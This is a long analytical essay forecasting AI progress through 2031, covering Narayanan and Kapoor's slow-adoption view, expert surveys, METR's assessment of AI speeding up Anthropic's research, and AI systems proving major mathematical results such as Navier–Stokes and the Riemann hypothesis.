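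Narayanan is best known for the argument that he and Sayash Kapoor, also at Princeton, make in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. Their central forecast, quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, is that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)".

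They base this forecast on a distinction between steps that people often treat as one. Researchers first improve a model, and then companies turn it into a product, such as a coding agent. Early users find out what the product is good for. Finally, organisations change how they work, which Narayanan expects to take decades. In July 2026 he thought this last step had not really begun even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early.

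His main comparison is with factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first tried replacing the engine with an electric one, which did not work well. They took 40 years to learn to put power wherever it was needed and arrange the factory around an assembly line, which also meant changing how they trained and hired workers.

AI's unreliability is another obstacle. Narayanan's team found that the reliability of leading agents had risen by only five or ten percentage points in about two years, while their accuracy had risen sharply. He argues that, for now, an agent can be general-purpose, work without supervision or handle high-stakes tasks, but it can't do all three at once.

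The forecast has held so far. In a May 2026 post in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. Narayanan adds that the number of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted about a decade ago that they would be practically extinct within five years. But this is an easy test for a forecast about decades, because the figures would look much the same if AI were going to transform the economy from 2028 onwards.

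Kapoor and Narayanan don't think individual AI models should change anyone's mind about where AI is heading. When some readers moved towards their view after a disappointing GPT-5, the pair replied on AI as Normal Technology that a single product was poor evidence. By the same reasoning, an impressive model would not refute them, so nobody can test their view quickly.

Kapoor and Narayanan have also accepted evidence of rapid progress. In May 2026, Google said a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code, so nobody could tell whether the agents had copied one of the many simple operating systems online. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without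 getting stuck.

Narayanan and Patel disagree about what is holding AI back. Narayanan thinks people will gradually realise the economic potential AI already has, even if models stop improving. Patel thinks the systems of 2025 would not have transformed the economy if progress had stopped, because it is so hard to get humanlike work out of them. If Patel is right, a model that learned on the job could spread through offices quickly, whereas Narayanan's view implies that companies would still need many years to reorganise around it.

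Patel's objection matters more for a forecast of what AI could do by 2031. Narayanan's is mainly about how much effect AI will have had by then, and he limits it to a world without a discontinuity such as AI improving itself. A constant-pace forecast also assumes no such discontinuity.

### Whether breakthroughs are missing

Some experts believe that more compute and training of the present kind will not be enough. As Hobbs and colleagues describe this view, AI relies on sophisticated memorisation, and its vast knowledge hides weak reasoning. If so, progress would stall until researchers found methods that learn more flexibly from less data. Experts the OECD team interviewed also pointed to causal reasoning and to systems that combine neural networks with symbolic logic. Other researchers dispute this view of AI's reasoning, because studies of models' inner workings have found that models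 form new abstract concepts and reason with them.

People who proposed definite limits have a poor record. Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of language models, once thought that a model trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) compares such claims with the claim that nobody can reach the Moon by building taller towers. Physics explains why towers won't work, but no known law sets a similar limit for language models.

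Carlini lists several supposed limits that models had partly crossed by March 2025. Critics said models could not learn from a handful of examples, reason for more than a fixed number of steps, or do better than their training data. But a model trained on chess games between weak players played better than anyone in those games. Carlini thought only one limit might last, that models can't create new knowledge, though he found it hard to say what would count as new. Models crossed that limit too, at least in mathematics, with the Navier–Stokes result.

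Another failed prediction was that language models would not get much better than GPT-4. Carlini had heard it only six months before he wrote, and reasoning models soon disproved it. But sceptics can reasonably reply that training models to reason was itself a new method. OpenAI's base models had nearly stopped advancing before 2026, so the old method may indeed have been reaching its limits when researchers found another.

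The recent trend already includes breakthroughs such as reasoning models, so a need for more of them doesn't mean that progress will slow down. Hobbs and colleagues think the record makes it reasonable to expect another breakthrough as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, within five years. Progress would slow if the missing methods were harder to find than the earlier ones. That is possible, but nobody knows how to measure in advance how hard a method will be to find.

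### How wide the range should be

Carlini instead concluded from these failed predictions that it is a mistake to rule out either very fast or modest progress. In March 2025, he said he would not be surprised if, within three to five years, language models were better than human experts at most or all economically useful cognitive tasks. He also would not be surprised if, after five years, they were only cheaper and somewhat better than the models of 2025. He expected something in between.

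His precedent for a plateau is the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget rose tenfold in the three years after 1958 and fourfold in the next four. It soon fell by half and never recovered, though someone who extended the earlier trend might have expected people to live on the Moon before long. AI has also advanced through rapidly growing spending, so it could stall if investors lose faith, even if nothing is wrong with the technology.

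Carlini named signs that would point to rapid growth or to a plateau. For rapid growth, he expected developers to train new models on the output of existing ones within a year or two, which they have done through reinforcement learning. The signs of a plateau would be more models that disappoint, as GPT-4.5 did, and a loss of funding, but spending has kept rising. The evidence so far favours growth, but it is too early to rule out the plateau Carlini described, because it could follow another year or two of progress.

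Hobbs and colleagues reached a similarly wide range. Using evidence up to October 2025, they described four paths to 2030 and found all of them plausible, but gave no probabilities. For each path, they estimated the length of task that AI would complete half the time by mid-2030.

| Path | Assumption | Software | Mathematics | Using websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Task lengths stop at twice their 2025 level | 4 hours | 3 hours | 4 minutes |
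| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 17 days | 1 hour |
| Progress continues | Doubling times stay the same | 24 days | Over a month | 14 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster | Over a month | Over a month | Over a month |

A "day" here appears to mean 24 hours of work, since eight doublings of GPT-5's horizon come to about 24 such days. If progress slowed, people would still have to define AI's tasks clearly and review its important decisions. If progress continued, AI could do many month-long professional tasks on a computer with only general directions, but would still be weak at continual learning. The nine experts the team interviewed mostly expected an outcome within the range of these two scenarios, with AI improving more slowly at physical tasks.

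In software, AI had passed the stalled path before the OECD published the paper. By May 2026 the best models had reached a software horizon of 16 hours, already a third of what the slowing path gives for 2030. AI could stay on the slowing path only if that horizon took another four years to triple.

The table also gives a reason to doubt that AI will remain good only at mathematics and code. In 2025, AI could handle software tasks of about two hours but website tasks of only about two minutes. The website horizon was doubling faster, however, so the gap would largely close by 2030 if both trends continued. This is weaker evidence about judgment, because finding something on a website is also a task with a clear goal.

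### When experts expect AI to match professionals

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. From April 20 to May 11, 2026, it asked them when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as an AI system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by 2025 standards. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

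The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their chances for each date gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. This is approximate, because the medians may come from different people, but it implies a chance well below 20% by the end of 2031.

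AI could be very capable in 2031 even if these late dates are right, because the milestone is demanding. An AI that beat most professionals in almost every office job would still miss the milestone if it lagged in one occupation. The AI would also have to convince most of the panel.

The panel's short-term answers suggest that experts expected a slowdown. The median expert gave even odds that AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave even odds for 2028. Near the end of the survey, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, about 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. If 80% horizons doubled every 196 days, the rate METR found for 50% horizons since 2019, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027. But some panelists may have answered before they saw the Mythos result, which was already close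 to the 3.4 hours the median expert expected for the end of 2026.

In an earlier survey, the same panel was too cautious about mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Navier–Stokes result came in 2026. The panel's median date for AGI, 2050, also predates that result. Knowing about it might not have changed the experts' answers much, because the AGI milestone depends on the occupation AI does worst, and mathematics is one of those it does best.

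## The case that acceleration has already begun

A constant-pace forecast extends the current pace of progress, but since November 2026 many researchers have doubted that this pace is steady. They think AI systems already do enough AI research to raise the yearly rate of progress, so the assumption of no acceleration fits 2025 better than it fits today.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The main evidence comes from inside one company, Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, four METR researchers studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and METR published their conclusions on November 5. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Anthropic gave the researchers benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on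 training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, code counts, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. It withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

The researchers found that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company had gained about as much in one year as it did in the two years between October 2023 and October 2025, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

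Overall, METR's researchers judge that the pace on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but they would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. They reached that range after weighing everything they saw, and it is wider than the interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which reflects statistical error in the scores.

They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. They guessed that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though Infobae reports that this guess was very uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be improving at roughly 1.2 times its old rate. METR also thought other causes had mattered a great deal in late 2025. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough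 might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted.

Outsiders can check little of this. The full assessment ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on the removed material. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

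METR contradicted Anthropic on one point, the size of the speed-up. After comparing the company's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, METR said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The public report had put the speed-up at less than twofold. METR got 1.97 from the private numbers, according to Rodriguez. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has passed a threshold it set for itself, two years of progress in one, partly because of what it expects from its next models. McCandlish was more guarded, saying "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much."

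### How far AI explains the speed-up

Anthropic's staff gave much larger figures than METR did. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. Someone who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the computers to run it.

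Counts of code are less subjective but also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) found that under every standard economic model he tried, the increase still implies that coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive, provided each line is as good and as concise as before.

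A simple model shows why. Suppose research output depends on coding and other work multiplied together, with coding given a weight s between 0 and 1. Eight times as much code then raises output by a factor of 8^s. Output doubles if s is one third and rises by about 68% if s is one quarter. The result depends heavily on the assumed quality of the code, since agents may write longer code for the same job. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's conclusion. Even a correct figure would describe only researchers' output, and the company's progress also depends on compute, which coding agents do not supply.

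Anthropic also rates AI's role in its research and development on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude worked at that level on 26% of the research and development Anthropic measured in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area.

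The timing makes it harder to attribute the speed-up to AI, because benchmark scores began to rise faster in October 2025, at least four months before Claude led even 1% of the work. More limited AI help may have contributed, since Claude became able to write code alone for hours at about the time scores began to rise faster. But the largest rise in automation came well after that, which fits METR's view that AI's share of the speed-up grew during the year.

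### A jump or a steeper line

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs tend to bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, Ord gets a pace of only about 1.4 times the old rate, according to Rodriguez. METR's finding on compute does not rule this out, because training compute can grow at a steady average rate but arrive in large steps, and a large step inside a one-year window makes the whole year look fast.

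A jump and a steeper line have very different consequences for 2031. After a jump, progress continues at the old rate from a higher starting point, while a steeper line adds the extra gain again every year.

Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos in an otherwise unchanged trend, though he was always sceptical of that reading. Unreleased models make it harder to defend. METR saw scores for Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, the codenames of three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026. All three were better than anything the public had used. Adding new internal models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9 times, the earlier figure being the one Anthropic had given with its Haiku 5.5 model.

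Public data lag behind actual progress and may understate it, because a company can use a model in its own research for months before selling it. Public progress can also speed up for a while when a company shortens the gap between training and release, even if research does not speed up. A forecaster should say whether unreleased models count, because the best systems may not yet be on sale at a deadline such as December 31, 2031.

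METR gave other reasons why it might have overestimated the speed-up. The AECI mainly covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so AI may have improved less at messier work. The baseline may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past, which could mean that Anthropic was catching up. In that case, the best AI in the world improved less sharply than Anthropic's models did.

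Some of these objections are weaker than others. The researchers repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out, and almost every version still gave about a doubling. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to test the comparison with other companies. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but the test convinced him of it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores were only the part of METR's case that Anthropic had left visible. This is true, but his reply relies on evidence that readers can't see.

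METR also gave reasons its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates seemed to have risen further in recent months, and the AECI had sometimes missed improvements in what models could do in practice. Mathematics is the best example, because AI's test scores there had not begun rising much faster even while AI was solving Millennium Prize Problems.

### Signs outside Anthropic

The acceleration that Epoch AI reported in April 2026 began earlier, with the arrival of reasoning models. On the three measures where progress sped up (the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), two separate straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The exact rate is uncertain, because several smoothly accelerating curves fitted any single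 measure about as well.

The fourth measure, an index made from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers had not focused on in training. Its scores also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change would have been hard to detect. Still, the pattern suggests that progress sped up where developers could train on checkable answers.

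The rate Epoch AI measured rose after people changed how they trained models, which doesn't show that AI was speeding up AI research. The rise still matters for METR's baseline, which starts in March 2024, just before the break that Ho and colleagues dated to April 2024. If Anthropic benefited from reasoning models as early as its rivals did, the doubling since October 2025 is a second acceleration. If it benefited later, part of the doubling is a delayed effect of the first.

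Another test is whether people are making discoveries faster. In the METR note *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked in public records for changes around January 2026. They used AI agents to collect and analyse the data, and expected some mistakes to remain.

Disclosures of security flaws rose most sharply. The maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by August 5. For cURL, a tool for transferring data, the count rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 in 2026 by late June. Serious flaws increased less than minor ones, and the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew much more slowly.

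Cunningham and Rush thought discovery in mathematics had probably accelerated but found it hard to measure. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers to the main preprint server in July, up from 377 in January, but these counts are a poor measure of the papers' value. They wrote before the Navier–Stokes result, so their cautious conclusion about famous problems is out of date.

Seven records of improvement in algorithms, the closest public counterpart to AI research, show no clear acceleration. Two of the seven are contests to train a neural network as quickly as possible. AI had contributed to both, but its five contributions to the nanoGPT contest, which involves training a small language model, made up a fairly small share of the total improvement. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, as it had since 2013.

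Cunningham and Rush called this a puzzle, because AI had recently set records on several optimisation problems with little computing. They suggested that people had spent far more on using AI to find security flaws, that some problems may suit AI better than others, and that companies keep improvements to their algorithms secret. Secrecy would reconcile their findings with METR's later ones from Anthropic. It also means that nobody can confirm from public evidence that progress on AI algorithms has accelerated, which is where acceleration would matter most.

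*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a newer benchmark, directly measures how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them on eight open-ended AI research problems. Jaffe and Sherburn call this ability experimental taste and measure it by compute, so a researcher who matches a human expert's score with half as much compute, in experiments run one after another, has twice the taste.

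Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared 20 models released since 2023 with the best human attempt on each. The leading models' advantage in compute had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Doubling every three months multiplies the advantage by 16 in a year, while the old rate increased it by about 80%. The 95% interval for the recent doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, and even five months would be far faster than the old rate. Jaffe and Sherburn have not released the problems, to keep them out of training data.

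Measuring taste by compute can make progress look dramatic, because a small improvement can save a lot of compute when scores rise only slowly with more experiments. The benchmark also sets the problem in advance, so it does not test whether AI can pick a question worth studying.

The technology writer Ramez Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests misrepresent work inside the companies, citing data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend implied. This is strong evidence against treating a benchmark trend as a measure of automated research. It is weaker evidence against METR's assessment, because Naam used little or no data from Anthropic and METR limited its estimate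 to well-specified tasks.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, responded to METR within a week. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures implied progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. This was five months ahead of their scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

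They now forecast when AI will become a "superhuman AI researcher", which is roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. All of them thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

Several of their calculations assume no further speed-up, which makes them constant-pace forecasts based on the recent pace.

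| What the authors extended | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

By comparison, their full model, which lets automation speed up progress, gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. The median was later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

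The closeness of the dates in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the calculations use Anthropic's internal data, and one of those relies on the same kind of staff estimate that METR considered very weak. Each also depends on an assumption about how high a measure must rise before AI can replace a whole research team, and no one has seen that happen. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn their main conclusions.

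Mowshowitz, who shares much of their alarm, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even if no one tried to slow AI development.

Under these forecasts, AI might take over most AI research by 2028 if the new pace continues, and it would then be odd to assume that the pace stayed constant until 2031. It could stay constant if ideas became harder to find or a shortage of compute held up experiments. METR saw no strong sign of such bottlenecks for the next 12 months, but it changed its view of them several times during the assessment. A constant pace from 2026 is therefore better understood as a middle case, in which growing help from AI roughly offsets the growing difficulty of making progress.

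### Which pace to hold constant

Anyone making a constant-pace forecast now should specify whether it uses the pace before or after October 2025. The table converts the five years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2031 into years of progress at Anthropic's older rate.

| Assumed pace | Multiple of the older rate | Years of older progress in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | 1 | 5 |
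| Current pace without AI's estimated share | About 1.2 | About 6 |
| Ord's reading of the scores | 1.4 | 7 |
| METR's estimate from benchmark scores | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 9.5 (7.5 to 14) |
| METR's wider range | 1.3 to 3 | 6.5 to 15 |

Rodriguez uses Claude to illustrate two years of progress. In late 2023, Claude was a chatbot that could not look at a photo or search the internet. By late 2025, according to Anthropic, it could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an app similar to Slack. Five years at the older pace would bring two and a half advances of that size, and five years at 1.9 times that pace would bring almost five. This is only a rough guide, because equal gains on a capability index may not be equally useful.

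The older pace suits a forecast of what AI could do if its help with research had never become important, while the newer pace suits a forecast of what will happen if today's conditions last. A forecast that uses the older pace should still start from the abilities of late 2026, since the gains of the past year won't disappear.

METR studied only one company, so neither figure necessarily applies to the best AI in the world. Totals can also mislead. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it grew. Progress at the frontier of capability could speed up in the same way if the lead passed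 from a slower developer to a faster one.

### Slowing down on purpose

Progress could also fall below the constant pace if developers chose to slow down. On September 12, 2026, while METR was still working at Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. OpenAI has meanwhile said it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

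OpenAI made a more specific proposal on November 30. According to The Next Web, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 that developers could easily game this measure and that it doesn't capture much of what makes models capable. A limit on text prediction would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could leave progress on tasks with checkable answers almost as fast as before.

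A slowdown would have to be substantial to undo the recent acceleration by the end of 2031. If progress ran at 1.9 times the older rate through 2027, it would then have to average about 0.78 times the older rate from 2028 through 2031, almost 60% below the current pace, to bring the total back down to five years of progress at the older rate. A shorter but complete pause could have the same effect if developers stopped improving their models for nearly two and a half of the five years and progress otherwise ran at 1.9 times the older rate.

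## Mathematics: from competition problems to open problems

Before 2026, forecasters disagreed about whether AI systems that could solve hard problems with known answers would also solve problems that nobody had solved. A strong student can often solve a contest problem by recognizing which standard method fits. Experts have usually already tried the standard methods on a famous open problem, so solving it seems to take a new idea. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says he thought the gap between these abilities might be larger than it was. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize-level problem by December 2027. AI went from its first olympiad gold medals, in July 2025, to the Navier–Stokes problem in only about 14 months.

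### Problems with known answers

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, sets six problems worth seven points each. AI systems first reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, but Ajeya Cotra notes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) that all of them failed problem 6, usually the hardest. OpenAI's system gave no answer to it. Scientific American, which interviewed two of the developers, presents the lack of an answer as progress against AI's tendency to make things up.

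OpenAI's system worked without tools or internet access, according to a post in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), which records discussions among users of Lean. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Other developers used Lean at the olympiad, and a timeline from Lean credits the start-up Harmonic with a gold-level result and ByteDance with a silver-level one. AI could therefore reach gold level with or without formal proofs. In July 2026, several systems scored a perfect 42.

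Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to be much harder than the olympiad. When it introduced the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Todd puts the top score at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The log-odds of the score rose by at least 3.5 in the 13 months to the end of 2025 and by about 3.2 in the next nine months, so progress did not slow as the score neared 100%. In September 2026, AI also saturated Tier 4, the hardest set of FrontierMath problems.

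These tests could not settle the dispute, because someone had already solved every problem in them. First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, came closer. Its ten problems came from leading experts' own specialties, and at least a couple had been open for years before those experts solved them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that contestants had to build complete arguments, which were hard to judge without an expert.

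### From minor results to famous ones

AI began with open problems that few people had heard of. In late 2025, the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved one without human help. The model used techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a better-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, about the maximum number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points in the plane.

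By August, AI was proving dozens of lesser theorems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. All ten results came with complete Lean proofs, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The proofs are still valid, but AI had less left to work out than OpenAI's announcement implied.

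The most important results came in the following four months.

| Date in 2026 | What AI proved | How |
|---|---|---|
| September 8 | Fluid flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations | About 10,000 OpenAI agents, 88 hours |
| October 6 | Full or partial solutions to 372 problems | Mostly one OpenAI agent and one prompt per result |
| October 26 | The Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, and that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | An OpenAI model |
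| November 20 | The Riemann hypothesis | One mathematician working with Claude, about six weeks |
| December | One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture | A Google DeepMind AI system |

The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little space a thin needle needs to turn in every direction. Researchers had long used the Exponential Time Hypothesis as an assumption about how slow the best algorithm for certain problems must be. The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture predicts the statistics of class groups, which measure how badly unique factorisation into primes fails in larger number systems.

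The October release is the best evidence of how broad this ability is, because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried. The model received about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Roughly 234 problems, or 6% of those tried, were therefore counted as fully solved. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did more than search for exceptions to existing conjectures.

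One result concerns the multiplication of large grids of numbers, which takes up much of the world's computing. For grids with n rows and n columns, the number of steps grows roughly as n raised to some power. The lowest known power had been about 2.37, and the model lowered it to 2.25. For n = 10,000, this would cut the number of steps about threefold if nothing else changed. But the method requires a lot of extra computation that this estimate leaves out, and a commentator quoted in Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) knew of no case where it was faster in practice.

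The results were also cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reported that each took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated would cost $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, OpenAI spent about $1,000 to $11,000 per published result.

OpenAI did not say which problems the model failed to solve, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it failed mainly on the most important problems or in particular fields, or what its success rate would be on a list chosen by mathematicians.

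### How AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous matter. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million Millennium Prize for determining whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth.

In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI's agents proved that the speed of a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can grow beyond any limit within a finite time, although its total energy stays finite. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force drives it into a vortex that spirals inwards and becomes ever longer and thinner. The difficulty was to make this happen without an infinite force. In the agents' solution, several terms in the equations become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. Real fluids can't do this because they consist of molecules.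 The proof doesn't cover a fluid on which no outside force acts.

People supplied much of the strategy. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had developed a way to stack infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. The force in their construction became too rough to meet the Clay Institute's conditions, according to Quanta Magazine, and the missing step was to keep the force smooth.

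OpenAI's researchers also made the main decisions about where to look. On September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, they set an unreleased model to work on all the unsolved ones. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents soon solved a related problem about fluids without friction. The researchers then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, showed them that solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. The agents worked out the proof themselves, exchanging 2.7 million messages. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

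Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method. Bubeck denied this, although Scientific American reports that OpenAI's solution used a similar method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Even by OpenAI's account, the agents finished a programme that people had begun.

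Another AI model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean. People still had to confirm that the formal statement correctly expressed the Clay Institute's problem. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof did not match the 166-page paper published with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians can rely on the theorem, but the paper won't necessarily explain why the checked proof works.

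### How Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that the real part of every other zero is exactly 1/2.

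These zeros determine how far the number of primes below x can differ from a standard estimate. If no zero has a real part above some value r, the error is at most about x^r, ignoring smaller factors. Before October 2026, nobody had proved that the zeros satisfy this condition for any r below 1. OpenAI's October release included a proof for r = 7/8, known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge and Claude lowered r to 1/2, which is the Riemann hypothesis. There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. With r = 7/8, the error in estimating that number is at most around 10^21, and with r = 1/2, around 10^12.

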